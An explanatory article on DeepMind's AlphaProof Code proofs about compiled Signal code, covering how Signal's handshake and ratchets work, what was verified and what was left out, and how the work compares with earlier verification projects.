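# Which parts of Signal Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code verified, and which it left out

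## How Signal's encryption works and what a machine-checked proof is

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind published computer-checked proofs that compiled code from Signal, the encrypted messaging app, has certain security properties. AI agents wrote the proofs. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced the work, and *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account. The code comes from libsignal, Signal's open-source library. The proofs cover only how two people set up a conversation and exchange messages. They do not cover group chats, Signal's servers or key generation, according to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net.

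The Signal Protocol is a set of published rules for end-to-end encryption, which allows only the devices in a conversation to read its messages, not the servers that carry them. It dates from 2013. WhatsApp, Google Messages and Facebook Messenger also use it, so billions of people depend on it. A conversation begins with a handshake that gives both devices a first shared key, and "ratchets" then keep replacing that key.

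### The handshake

Suppose Alice wants to message Bob, whose phone is off. Their phones need a shared secret key before she can encrypt anything, but everything they send each other to agree on one passes through a server that an attacker might control. *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol* (Kret and Schmidt, 2023) specifies Signal's solution, a handshake that combines Diffie–Hellman key exchange with a newer technique, the key encapsulation mechanism.

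In a Diffie–Hellman exchange, Alice holds a private number *a* and publishes *aG*, a point on an elliptic curve that her phone computes from *a* and a fixed point *G*. Bob holds *b* and publishes *bG*. Alice computes *a(bG)* and Bob computes *b(aG)*, which are the same point. An eavesdropper who sees *aG* and *bG* cannot feasibly compute the shared point from them with a conventional computer. A large enough quantum computer could recover *a* from *aG*, so somebody who records encrypted traffic today could decrypt it if such a machine is built. Cryptographers designed key encapsulation mechanisms such as Kyber, now standardised as ML-KEM, to resist attacks by quantum computers. Bob publishes a public key, which Alice's phone uses to produce a random secret and a ciphertext that encrypts it. Recovering the secret from the ciphertext requires Bob's private key.

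Because Bob may be offline when Alice writes, his phone uploads the public halves of several keys to the server in advance:

- a long-term identity key, which it uploads once;
- a signed prekey, which it replaces every week or month, say, and signs with the identity key;
- a stock of one-time prekeys, each good for a single handshake;
- a stock of one-time post-quantum prekeys, and a "last-resort" one for when the stock runs out, all signed with the identity key.

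Alice's phone fetches a selection of these, the prekey bundle, and checks the signatures. If any check fails, it stops. Without the signatures a malicious server could hand Alice prekeys of its own making, steal Bob's identity key later, and then work out the key she had used. Next her phone generates a fresh "ephemeral" key pair for this handshake alone, encloses a secret SS for Bob's post-quantum prekey, and computes the shared key SK:

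```
DH1 = DH(Alice's identity key,  Bob's signed prekey)
DH2 = DH(Alice's ephemeral key, Bob's identity key)
DH3 = DH(Alice's ephemeral key, Bob's signed prekey)
DH4 = DH(Alice's ephemeral key, Bob's one-time prekey)

SK  = KDF(DH1 || DH2 || DH3 || DH4 || SS)
```

The two bars mean that the phone joins the values end to end. KDF stands for key derivation function, which turns secret input into a key that looks random to anyone who lacks part of that input. DH1 and DH2 tie SK to the identities of the two people. DH3 and DH4 bring in keys that the phones will soon delete, though the phone omits DH4 if Bob's one-time prekeys have run out. SS protects against an eavesdropper who stores the messages and might one day solve all four Diffie–Hellman exchanges, but would still lack SS.

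Alice's phone then deletes the ephemeral private key and the intermediate results. It sends Bob her identity key, the ephemeral public key, the ciphertext that holds SS, a note of which prekeys it used, and a first encrypted message. When Bob's phone comes online, it repeats the calculation using its own private keys, decrypts the message, and deletes the one-time private keys.

All this depends on Alice and Bob having each other's real identity keys. Alice got Bob's from the server, and unless the two of them compare keys some other way, such as by scanning a QR code, they have no cryptographic assurance of whom they are talking to. *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages*, by the security firm Symbolic Software, analyzes Signal's older handshake, which lacks the post-quantum part. It checks the confidentiality and authenticity of each of three messages. With genuine identity keys,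 five of the six checks passed. The check that failed was for the authenticity of Alice's first message, which the handshake cannot fully secure until Bob has answered. When the attacker could swap the identity keys, all six failed.

PQXDH protects recorded conversations against a future quantum computer, but Kret and Schmidt state that it does not stop an attacker who already has one during the handshake from posing as Alice or Bob, because the identity keys are ordinary elliptic-curve keys.

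### The Double Ratchet

If Alice and Bob encrypted everything under SK, anyone who stole that key could read the whole conversation. The Double Ratchet, specified in *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025), starts with SK but immediately replaces it with new keys.

Each phone keeps one chain key for the messages it sends and another for those it receives. Alice's sending chain matches Bob's receiving chain. For every message, the phone feeds the chain key into a KDF, which produces a message key and the next chain key. The phone encrypts the message with the message key, then deletes that key and the old chain key. Nobody can run the KDF backwards, so a thief who takes the current chain key can't use it to read earlier messages, but could derive every later key in the chain.

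Fresh Diffie–Hellman exchanges cut that thief off. Every message carries, in its header, the sender's current ratchet public key. When Bob's phone sees a new one from Alice, it combines it with its own ratchet private key and mixes the result into a third stored key, the root key:

```
(new root key, new chain key) = KDF(root key, DH output)
```

That yields the chain for messages from Alice. Bob's phone then throws away its ratchet key pair, generates a new one, and repeats the step to get a new chain for its replies. Bob's next message carries the new public key, and Alice's phone does the same when it receives the key. Perrin and colleagues call this back-and-forth a "ping-pong". New Diffie–Hellman secrets therefore enter when the conversation changes direction. If Alice sends twenty messages in a row, each has a different key, but all the keys come from one chain.

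Messages sometimes arrive late or in the wrong order, so Signal numbers their headers. If there is a gap in the numbers, the receiving phone derives the keys for the missing messages and stores them until those messages arrive.

### SPQR and the Triple Ratchet

A quantum computer could break the Diffie–Hellman exchanges in the Double Ratchet, but not the hash functions its chains depend on. An attacker with a quantum computer who once stole a session's keys could solve each later exchange from the public keys in the message headers and keep reading the conversation indefinitely. To prevent this, Signal's engineers Connell and Schmidt (2025) introduced a second ratchet, the Sparse Post-Quantum Ratchet (SPQR), in *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets*.

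SPQR works on the same principle, with ML-KEM in place of Diffie–Hellman. One phone sends an ML-KEM public key, the other returns a ciphertext containing a new secret, and both mix that secret into a root key from which they derive new sending and receiving chains. A Diffie–Hellman public key takes 32 bytes, but an ML-KEM public key takes 1,184 and the ciphertext 1,088, which is too much to attach to every short text. SPQR therefore cuts them into small chunks and adds one chunk to each message. An erasure code, which adds redundancy, lets the receiving phone rebuild the whole from any large enough set of chunks, so an attacker cannot block the exchange by dropping one particular chunk. Each completed exchange starts a new "epoch".

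This makes SPQR slow, hence "sparse". One public key fills about 38 chunks, so sending it takes about as many messages from the same person. Signal's engineers simulated designs that ran several exchanges at once. New epochs came faster, but the phone had to store several unused private keys, so one theft exposed more messages. The engineers instead chose a design that overlaps parts of a single exchange.

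The Triple Ratchet is the Double Ratchet and SPQR side by side. The phone expands SK into two separate starting keys, one for each. For every message it asks both ratchets for a key and combines the answers:

```
encryption key = KDF(Double Ratchet key, SPQR key)
```

An attacker has to break both the elliptic curve and ML-KEM to get the combined key. If SPQR gave no protection, the Double Ratchet would still protect messages. In the roll-out that began in October 2025, however, a phone with SPQR can drop it if the first message or reply it receives shows that the other phone's app does not support it. After that first round trip, the choice can't change for the rest of the session.

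### What the four properties protect

The DeepMind proofs concern four properties: handshake secrecy, authentication, forward secrecy and post-compromise security. To see how they differ, suppose Alice and Bob exchange ten messages, with Alice sending the odd-numbered ones and Bob the even-numbered ones. Right after Bob sends message 6, a thief copies every key on his phone and puts the phone back. The thief has recorded all the encrypted traffic from the start and keeps listening afterwards, without interfering. Bob deletes each message once he has read or sent it, since no protocol protects text still stored on a stolen phone.

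| Property | Meaning | Messages it protects here |
|---|---|---|
| Handshake secrecy | Only the two parties know the first shared key of the conversation | Message 1 directly, and the starting point of all later keys |
| Authentication | A message accepted as coming from a person was sent by that person | 1 to 6 (message 1 fully only once Bob has replied) |
| Forward secrecy | Earlier messages stay secret if somebody steals keys later | 1 to 6 |
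| Post-compromise security | Later messages become secret again after a theft of keys, under stated conditions | 8 to 10 |

The thief can read message 7. Alice's phone encrypts it under a chain that depends on her newest ratchet key and the one Bob's phone sent with message 6. The thief has the root key and the private half of Bob's ratchet key, so the thief can repeat the calculation. When Bob's phone receives message 7, it generates a new ratchet key pair. Message 8 depends on two private keys that the thief has never seen, so the copied keys are useless from then on. If Bob had sent three more messages before Alice answered, the thief could have read those too.

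The condition that the thief only listens is important because an active attacker could use the copied keys to write a message 7 that Bob's phone accepts as Alice's, or insert their own ratchet keys and stay in the middle of the conversation indefinitely. Bob's stolen identity key would also let the attacker start new conversations in his name. Perrin and colleagues say that anyone who suspects a theft must replace the keys immediately.

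Forward secrecy also has exceptions. If message 3 was lost in transit, Bob's phone may still hold the key for it, and the thief now has that key. If the server had run out of one-time prekeys of both kinds when Alice first wrote, the thief can use the longer-lived prekeys on Bob's phone to reconstruct SK and decrypt message 1.

A thief with a quantum computer could also read messages 7 to 10, which were sent after the theft. Only SPQR can restore the session's security against that attacker. It needs two new secrets to do so, and ten messages do not carry enough chunks to produce even one.

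### Specification, proof and kernel

Programmers usually check that software does what it should by testing it on examples. A test of the handshake might pick keys for Alice and Bob, run both sides and compare the results. A million runs cover a million pairs of keys, but each person has about 2^251 possible private keys on the curve that Signal uses. An error that shows up only for rare keys, or for a malformed message that no tester thought of, can go undetected however many tests are run.

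Formal verification replaces the examples with a theorem. Somebody first writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what should hold, including definitions of all the terms in it. A proof then derives the statement by steps of logic. Beneficial AI Foundation's *PQXDH in Lean*, a project separate from DeepMind's, contains a simple case: if Alice and Bob generated their keys honestly and the key encapsulation mechanism returns the secret that went into it, then both derive the same PQXDH key. The core of the argument fits on one line:

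```
a(bG) = (ab)G = (ba)G = b(aG)
```

This argument holds for every pair of numbers *a* and *b* because it doesn't depend on their values. Both phones feed identical values into the KDF, so they must get identical keys out.

The example also shows how much depends on the specification. A handshake that gave everyone the key zero would satisfy that theorem, because the theorem requires only that the keys match, not that they are secret. A specification of secrecy must also describe an attacker: what they can intercept, which keys they can steal and when, and how much they can compute. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that a proof "rules out every bug or attack that would violate those properties", so it does not cover attacks outside the specification.

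Proofs about real programs are far too long for people to check by eye, so researchers write them in languages that a computer can check, such as Lean. Lean has a small program at its core, called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. It is therefore reasonable to let AI agents write proofs, even though their arguments can look convincing and be wrong, because the kernel rejects any proof with a faulty step.

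The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean for Signal, which nobody has to read to trust the result. But people do have to get right the part that the kernel takes as given, which Chaudhuri and colleagues put at about 26,000 lines. It consists of the specifications and a mathematical description of how the processor's instructions behave. The kernel can confirm that a proof matches its specification, but people have to judge whether the specification says what Alice and Bob would want it to say.

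### Design, source code and compiled code

"Signal has been verified" can mean three different things, depending on what the theorem is about.

A machine-checked proof may be about the design, meaning the protocol as specified on paper. Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues, in *Formal verification of the PQXDH Post-Quantum key agreement protocol*, studied the handshake at this level with two automated tools, ProVerif and CryptoVerif. Such work finds mistakes that careful programming can't fix. With some key encapsulation mechanisms, for example, an attacker who has stolen one of Bob's post-quantum prekeys can take a secret encapsulated for that prekey and encapsulate it again for another one. Alice would use the stolen prekey without Bob noticing, and one theft would endanger sessions that should have been independent of it. Kyber prevents this because it mixes the public key into the secret.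 For other mechanisms, Kret and Schmidt's specification requires an extra safeguard.

A program can be faulty even when its design is sound. In *From Specs to Apps*, Said, Morio and colleagues (2026) explain that programmers may leave out a step that matters for security, use a different cryptographic building block, or introduce bugs. When the researchers compared running apps with formal models of the protocol, they found undocumented differences between libsignal and the modified copy of it in WhatsApp.

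Source-code verification checks the code that programmers write, which for libsignal is mostly Rust. Signal has done some of this itself. Connell and Schmidt describe how a tool called hax translates SPQR's Rust code into F*, another proof language, every time a developer submits a change. The F* proofs establish that core parts of the code compute what they should and that the code never crashes on a failed internal check. Signal had also verified SPQR's design in ProVerif, but no theorem showed that the code has the security properties proved for the design. Instead, the engineers wrote the Rust to resemble the ProVerif models closely so that a person could compare the two.

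Before a phone can run Rust code, a compiler has to translate it into machine instructions, rearranging much of it in the process. A faulty compiler can introduce errors even when the source code is correct. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore proved the protocol's security properties about the compiled code. They describe the results as the first proofs to connect such guarantees with the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol implementation. This approach removes the need to trust the compiler, but requires trusting a mathematical description of the processor instead. It also ties the theorems to one particular compiled file, which EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reported was a small command-line program linked with libsignal, not the app on Alice's phone.

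## The program that was checked

The DeepMind researchers proved their theorems about a single executable file. It combines version 0.105.4 of libsignal; Signal's separate spqr library, which contains the code for SPQR; and the harness, a small command-line program that calls libsignal. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports that the team compiled the libraries for 64-bit ARM Linux with the standard Rust compiler. The file uses the AArch64 instruction set, as most phones do, but it isn't installed on people's phones. Signal's apps are much larger programs, which Signal builds separately.

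### The harness

libsignal is a library, so its functions run only when another program calls them. When Alice writes to Bob, that program is the Signal app. In libsignal's Rust code, `process_prekey_bundle` starts a session from the keys that Alice's phone fetched from the server, `message_encrypt` encrypts her messages and `message_decrypt` decrypts the replies. The researchers needed a harness, a program that takes the app's place and has a definite starting point, inputs and outputs, so that they could state theorems about what it does. EconoTimes reported that the harness handles session set-up and message exchange between two people, but did not list its commands or the libsignal functions that each one calls.

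Rust's build tools normally leave out functions that a program can never reach, so the choice of commands affects which parts of libsignal are included. The library also contains code for group chats and for hiding the sender of a message from the server, among other things. A harness for one-to-one chats doesn't need any of that code, so the theorems cover only part of the library.

Chaudhuri and colleagues use "unmodified code" to mean Signal's code, since the harness did not exist before the study. The DeepMind team left Signal's code as it was, whereas researchers often rewrite software before verifying it because a loop or data structure that runs fast can be hard to reason about. Their proof then covers the rewritten program, and somebody still has to show that the original behaves the same way.

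The harness does affect what the theorems mean. libsignal leaves storage to the program that calls it, so the app supplies the functions that save and load sessions, identity keys and prekeys. Forward secrecy depends on those functions. After each message, libsignal produces a new session state without the old chain key, and the app has to overwrite the old state with the new one. If an app kept every old state, say in an automatic backup, a thief who found them could decrypt old messages even if libsignal had no bugs. A theorem about the harness applies to the harness's way of storing keys. According to VPNLab.io, the researchers expect their results to carry over to the phone apps only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. The apps would also have to store keys as carefully as the harness does.

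The version number also matters because Signal releases new versions of libsignal often. Said and Morio's comparison of apps and models, which appeared in September 2026, cites version 0.88.1 from the same year. Compiling a new version, or the same version with a newer compiler, produces a different file. The theorems don't apply to that file until somebody adapts the proofs and Lean's kernel accepts them again. Much of the old proof may be reusable, depending on how much the instructions have changed.

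### From instructions to a security theorem

To see how a theorem about secrecy can apply to a file full of machine instructions, take the moment in the handshake when Alice's phone checks the signature on Bob's prekey. The fragments below are simplified illustrations, not code from libsignal or from the DeepMind proofs. In Rust, a programmer might write:

```
if !signature_is_valid(prekey) { return Err(BadSignature); }
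```

The compiler turns this into something like:

```
bl   check_signature   ; call the checking function, which puts 1 or 0 in register w0
cbz  w0, reject        ; if w0 is zero, jump to the instruction labelled "reject"
```

In the file, each of these instructions is a pattern of 32 bits. Lean has no built-in description of ARM processors, so it needs a set of definitions, called a semantics, that specifies what each pattern does. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their semantics as one of the three components of AlphaProof Code, alongside an agent that helps people write specifications and a team of agents that write proofs.

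A semantics of this kind usually represents the processor as a state, which consists of the contents of its registers and memory, a few flags, and the address of the next instruction, called the program counter or *pc*. Each instruction is then a function that takes one state and returns the next. For the jump above, it looks like this:

```
cbz w0, target:
    if w0 = 0    then  pc := target
    otherwise          pc := pc + 4
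```

Running the program means applying these functions over and over, starting with the file loaded into memory. A run is therefore a mathematical object, and a single proof can cover every run, whatever bytes arrive from the network.

Here, one such statement is that if the program reaches the instruction after `cbz`, then `check_signature` did not return 0. The proof has two cases. If *w0* is zero, the program jumps to "reject" and never reaches the next instruction. If *w0* isn't zero, the signature check succeeded. A proof about a whole program combines many small statements like this into a large one, that for any input the program either produces a certain output or stops with an error. `check_signature` would also need a proof, but the DeepMind team relied on specifications for cryptographic primitives such as signatures and did not verify their code.

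A statement about outputs is still only about bytes and registers, not about Alice, Bob or an attacker. Security theorems concern an abstract protocol in which people follow rules for sending and accepting messages while an attacker interferes. Verification researchers usually connect the two by showing that every run of the program matches a run of the abstract protocol. Whenever the program sends bytes, they must encode a message that the rules allow at that point. If this holds, anyone who could break the program by sending it carefully chosen bytes could also break the abstract protocol, which the security theorem rules out.

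If the compiled code skipped the signature check, the program would send Alice's first message even when given a forged prekey, whereas under the protocol's rules her phone would stop. The two runs would no longer match, so nobody could complete the proof.

In their paper, Chaudhuri and colleagues first set out what they call "binary-level guarantees". They then give two sets of security proofs, one in a symbolic model, where cryptography is perfect, and one in a computational model, where an attacker has limited computing power.

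### Why the compiler no longer matters

If the Rust compiler had a rare bug and produced `cbnz`, "jump if not zero", where it should have produced `cbz`, Alice's phone would reject Bob's real prekeys and accept forged ones. The Rust source would still be correct, and so would any proof about it.

A proof about machine code starts from the bytes in the file, so it fails if they include a wrong instruction, whether that came from a compiler bug or a tampered compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a main reason for working with binaries, and adds that the same method covers programs in any language, including handwritten machine code. Leip also argues that a full description of the machine is smaller than a full description of a programming language, which leaves less for people to get wrong.

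The disadvantage is that compiling discards much of the information that makes a program easy to reason about. For example, Rust's rules guarantee that while one part of a program is changing a piece of data, no other part can touch it. Machine code has only addresses, so a proof has to show again that two pieces of data never overlap in memory. This probably helps explain why the proofs for Signal run to millions of lines.

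Another solution is to prove that the compiler itself is correct. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that its machine code behaves as the source code does, so a theorem about the source also holds for the machine code. *CompCert4Lean: Porting a Verified C Compiler to Lean in Six Weeks with Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) brought such a compiler to Lean, the language DeepMind used. The port could not have replaced the work on Signal, though, because libsignal is mostly Rust. Signal would need a verified Rust compiler and would have to build its apps with it.

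### Signal Shot and proofs about source code

Signal itself is taking part in a project, Signal Shot, that works from the Rust source. It runs the project with the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Lean FRO (2026) calls Signal Shot a "public moonshot". It's separate from DeepMind's project, although the people involved know each other. Chaudhuri and Kohli sit with Leo de Moura of the Lean FRO on the steering committee of CSLib, a Lean library for computer science.

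Signal Shot uses a tool called Aeneas to translate Rust into Lean. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) explains how it works. A companion tool, Charon, takes the program from the Rust compiler in MIR, a simplified form that the compiler produces partway through its work. Aeneas then turns each function into a mathematical function, with no memory or pointers. Take a function that adds one to a message counter:

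```
Rust:  fn advance(counter: &mut u32) { *counter += 1; }

Lean:  def advance (counter : U32) : Result U32 := counter + 1
```

The Rust function changes a number in place. The Lean function, slightly simplified here, takes the old number and returns the new one. `Result` allows for failure, because a 32-bit counter can overflow. The translation is possible because Rust prevents the rest of the program from accessing the counter while the function is using it. People or AI agents can then prove things about the Lean function without adding anything to the Rust code.

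The Beneficial AI Foundation divides Signal Shot into stages. In one, researchers define the protocols and attackers abstractly and prove security properties of PQXDH, the Double Ratchet and SPQR. In another, they translate functions from libsignal and spqr with Aeneas and prove that each does what it should. A later stage, "bridging", connects the functions to the protocols. Chaudhuri and colleagues made the same connection for machine code.

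The Beneficial AI Foundation has published a statement of its central theorem about PQXDH but marks the theorem as incomplete. The theorem is about the design and assumes an attacker who controls the network but can't break the cryptography. It lists five properties: authentication, forward secrecy, independence of sessions from one another, protection of recorded messages against later decryption, and resistance to "key compromise impersonation", in which a thief who has Alice's identity key uses it to pose as Bob to her.

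If Signal Shot succeeds, its theorems about Rust source will apply to every program that Signal builds from that source, on Android, iOS or anything else, provided that Charon, Aeneas and the Rust compiler all work correctly. DeepMind's theorems require less trust but apply to only one file for one kind of processor. Having both would be better than having either alone, because a mistake in one description of the code is unlikely to appear in the other.

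Other groups have already used Rust-to-Lean translation on production code. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) combined Aeneas and a similar tool, hax, with libraries of mathematical definitions and two AI systems that wrote the proofs. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the same approach for the company's cryptographic library. Researchers write a formal specification from an algorithm's published standard, translate the Rust code with Aeneas, and prove that the translated code matches the specification. Both projects show that source-level proofs are practical, but they verify building blocks rather than a protocol such as Signal's.

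Signal's existing checks on spqr also start from the Rust source. Bhargavan (2025), in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, writes that the verification company Cryspen worked with Signal on SPQR from the start of the design through to the code. Signal's checks run again with every change to the library, so they cover new versions, which DeepMind's proofs do not yet do. But they don't prove that an attacker can't read Alice's messages.

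Signal also uses verified code for one of its primitives. The OpenSSL Conference slides *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* list Signal, Firefox and OpenSSH as users of the ML-KEM code in libcrux, a Rust library. A dispute over libcrux shows how easily people can lose track of which code a proof covers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reports that the firm had published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two other libraries developed by CE Labs. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Both sides could be right, because a library can contain both verified and unverified functions. CE Labs added that it would be interested to hear of any bug introduced by its code generation tools, a kind of bug that a proof about source code cannot rule out.

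### Earlier proofs about binaries and new implementations

Proofs about machine code for ARM processors are not new either. AWS's *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes one for a decryption routine that Amazon uses to protect stored data. Programmers wrote the routine directly in assembly language, the readable form of machine code, and made it fast by repeating the body of the main loop five times. It accepts anything from 16 bytes to 16 megabytes, with special steps for data that doesn't fill a whole number of blocks, and the proof covers all of these cases. However, the routine is a primitive with a fixed task, and its specification doesn't include an attacker. Leip's result, from two weeks before DeepMind's, covers more of the software around a program. It includes everything that a Linux process does as it runs one file for x86 processors, even the code of the standard C library, but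 it doesn't concern a cryptographic protocol.

CryptoBap is closer to what DeepMind did. Nasrabadi, Künnemann and Nemati presented it in 2023 as a tool for checking protocols in ARM and RISC-V machine code. It translates the instructions into a simpler language and follows every path through the program, with symbols such as "some key" in place of actual bytes. This produces a model of the messages the program sends and accepts. ProVerif and CryptoVerif, the tools that Bhargavan and colleagues used on the design of PQXDH, then check the model for secrecy and authentication. Nasrabadi and colleagues applied CryptoBap to TinySSH, a small server for remote logins, and to WireGuard, a popular protocol for virtual private networks.

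CryptoBap extracts its model automatically, which saves a lot of work, but it handles only loops that repeat a bounded number of times. Its users also have to trust several large programs, namely ProVerif, CryptoVerif and the translators between CryptoBap's stages. With AlphaProof Code, Lean's kernel checks the reasoning about both the instructions and the protocol.

Researchers had also verified versions of Signal that they wrote themselves. In 2019, Protzenko and colleagues published LibSignal*, an implementation of the protocol written in F* and compiled for web browsers. They proved that it handles memory safely and computes what its specification requires. In 2021, Bhargavan and others used DY*, a framework for protocol code in F*, to prove forward secrecy and post-compromise security for a runnable version of Signal, over any number of messages. A program written with its proof in mind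 is far easier to verify. But Alice and Bob's phones run libsignal, and proofs about other programs can't rule out bugs in libsignal.

### Whether the proofs are the first of their kind

DeepMind's claim to be first has appeared in several versions. In their abstract, Chaudhuri and colleagues limit it to proofs that connect a protocol's security to "the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol implementation". Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security specifications* (2026) reports the claim that nobody had previously used AI to verify a widely deployed messaging protocol's implementation at this depth. According to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* and VPNLab.io, Kohli and Chaudhuri made a much broader claim in their announcement, that nobody had formally verified the implementation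 of such a widely deployed protocol by any method.

The broadest version of DeepMind's claim is hard to defend. TLS, which protects connections to websites, is at least as widely deployed as Signal's protocol, and in 2013 Bhargavan and colleagues published miTLS, a TLS implementation with a machine-checked security proof. Few people ever used miTLS, so DeepMind could reply that it meant implementations in wide use. But in 2023 Arquint and colleagues verified a substantial part of the official Go implementation of WireGuard's key exchange, showing that the code has security properties already proved for the design with a tool called Tamarin.

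The claim in the paper is narrower, and most of the earlier work falls outside it for one reason or another:

| Project | Code | Level | Proves security of a protocol? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Code | libsignal and spqr, called by a harness | Machine code | Yes |
| Signal's own checks | spqr | Source | No, only that functions work correctly |
| Signal Shot | libsignal and spqr | Source | Planned |
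| Amazon's AES-XTS proof | One decryption routine | Machine code | No |
| LibSignal* | New implementation of Signal | Source | No, mainly that the code is correct |
| DY* | New version of Signal | Source | Yes |
| miTLS | New implementation of TLS | Source | Yes |
| Arquint and colleagues | Part of WireGuard's official Go code | Source | Yes |
| CryptoBap | TinySSH and WireGuard | Machine code | Yes, secrecy and authentication |

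Newzroom dot Africa also mentions seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof about its implementation, but seL4 is not a cryptographic protocol.

The two WireGuard projects make it hard to say whether DeepMind was first. Both connect the security of a widely used protocol to code that implements it, so the answer depends on how strictly one reads "unmodified" and on whether covering part of an implementation is enough. Partial coverage is a weak objection for DeepMind to raise, since its own harness reaches only part of libsignal. DeepMind has a better argument in the properties it proved. CryptoBap checked secrecy and authentication, whereas the Signal proofs also include post-compromise security, which depends on how keys change over a long conversation.

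The claim is much stronger for Signal's own code, because none of the earlier projects had proved that libsignal as a whole protects a conversation from an attacker. Cryspen's slides, *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, report the security proofs for PQXDH's design, followed by the question "But is the Signal Implementation Secure?" The next slides are about verifying ML-KEM, a single primitive. DeepMind's work did build partly on earlier verification of Signal by people without AI, according to VPNLab.io.

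## Theorems that treat the cryptography as perfect

DeepMind's agents proved ten theorems, according to VPNLab.io. Chaudhuri and colleagues divide the proofs into a symbolic set and a computational set. The table combines news coverage of the proofs.

| Property | Part of Signal | Model | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake secrecy | PQXDH | Symbolic | Includes one who gets a quantum computer later |
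| Handshake authentication | PQXDH | Not reported | Not reported |
| Message confidentiality | PQXDH with the Triple Ratchet | Computational | Has conventional computers only |
| Message authenticity | PQXDH with the Triple Ratchet | Computational | Has conventional computers only |
| Forward secrecy | PQXDH with the Triple Ratchet | Computational | Has conventional computers only |
| Post-compromise security | PQXDH with the Triple Ratchet | Computational | Has conventional computers only |
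| The Triple Ratchet is no weaker than the Double Ratchet | Triple Ratchet | Not reported | Not reported |
| Any remaining theorems | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

VPNLab.io mentions only forward secrecy and post-compromise security. The other rows come from EconoTimes and anoni.net, which list properties instead of theorems, so one row may stand for several theorems. Handshake secrecy is the only property the two sites explicitly place in the symbolic set. They give some conditions for the other properties but don't say whether a symbolic version exists. The exact theorem statements are in DeepMind's released Lean files.

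Said and Morio used Tamarin, an automated tool, to prove symbolic theorems about Signal's design, and they published them with every condition spelled out. These theorems are not DeepMind's, but they show what a theorem of this kind has to allow and exclude.

### What the attacker can do

The attacker in DeepMind's model controls the network and Signal's servers, and may also steal long-term keys or one person's entire state, anoni.net reports. It can read, block, delay, copy and alter every message, and make up new ones. Controlling the servers also lets it choose which prekeys Alice's phone receives. For example, it could withhold Bob's one-time prekeys so that her phone leaves out DH4. It can't pass off a false identity key as Bob's, because the proofs assume that Alice and Bob have each other's real identity keys from the start.

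Stealing a long-term key does less damage than stealing the entire state. A thief who has Bob's entire state can decrypt Alice's next message to him, but his identity key alone isn't enough to read a conversation they have already started.

No protocol could keep that message secret, so a theorem about secrecy has to list exceptions. It usually takes this form:

```
if    the attacker knows the key,
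then  the attacker had stolen X before the handshake,
  or  the attacker stole both Y and Z,
  or  ...
```

The fewer exceptions there are, the stronger the theorem is.

### Messages as expressions

In a symbolic model, a message is an expression, not a string of bytes. If Alice encrypts "meet at six" with the key *k*, the result is `enc("meet at six", k)`. The attacker collects every expression that the phones send and can work out new ones only by fixed rules, such as these:

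```
from enc(m, k) and k    get m
from m and k            get enc(m, k)
from c                  get msgkey(c) and next(c)
```

The last rule describes Signal's chains, with *c* as the chain key. Researchers call this kind of opponent a Dolev–Yao attacker, after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, who introduced the idea in the early 1980s.

Suppose the attacker has recorded `enc("meet at six", msgkey(c))` and nothing else. No rule extracts the text without the key, so the text stays secret however long the attacker tries. If the attacker also steals *c*, they can derive the message key and then the text. If they steal `next(c)` instead, the text stays secret, because no rule derives *c* from `next(c)`.

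A proof has to show that no sequence of steps by Alice, Bob and the attacker gives the attacker the secret. Signal conversations have no maximum length, so nobody can check the sequences one by one. *LeanDY* (Jeanteur, Solitro and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem in Lean by labelling expressions, for example as public or as private to Bob. An expression private to Bob becomes public if the attacker compromises him. The paper then proves that each step of the protocol, and each move open to the attacker, preserves the rule that everything on the network is public. If the rule holds at the start and every step preserves it, it holds after any number of steps. A value that is still private therefore can't have reached the attacker. The paper applies the method to payment channels, a way of making payments on a blockchain, and not to Signal.

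### Handshake secrecy and the quantum attacker

A theorem about handshake secrecy has to say when an attacker could learn SK, the handshake key. In Said and Morio's version for Bob's side, if Bob's phone completes a handshake with Alice and the attacker learns SK, at least one of these things must have happened:

- before Bob's phone finished, the attacker stole Alice's identity key, Bob's identity key or Bob's signed prekey;
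- the attacker stole both of the one-time prekeys that Bob's phone used, the ordinary one and the post-quantum one;
- the attacker could already break Diffie–Hellman before Bob's phone finished;
- the attacker broke Diffie–Hellman later and also stole Bob's post-quantum prekey.

The theorem includes forward secrecy for the handshake key. Stealing the identity keys after the handshake is not on the list, so an attacker who does only that learns nothing about SK.

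DeepMind's theorem also covers a future quantum attacker, according to EconoTimes. The news reports do not explain how its specification represents the quantum computer. Said and Morio do it by adding one rule:

```
from xG    get x
```

The new rule gives the attacker the private key behind any Diffie–Hellman public key that an honest person's phone has produced. An attacker who recorded the handshake can then compute all four Diffie–Hellman values in SK, but the rule doesn't help them decrypt the ciphertext that holds the post-quantum secret SS.

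The argument holds only if the attacker gets a quantum computer after the handshake, because PQXDH does not stop an attacker who already has one from posing as Alice.

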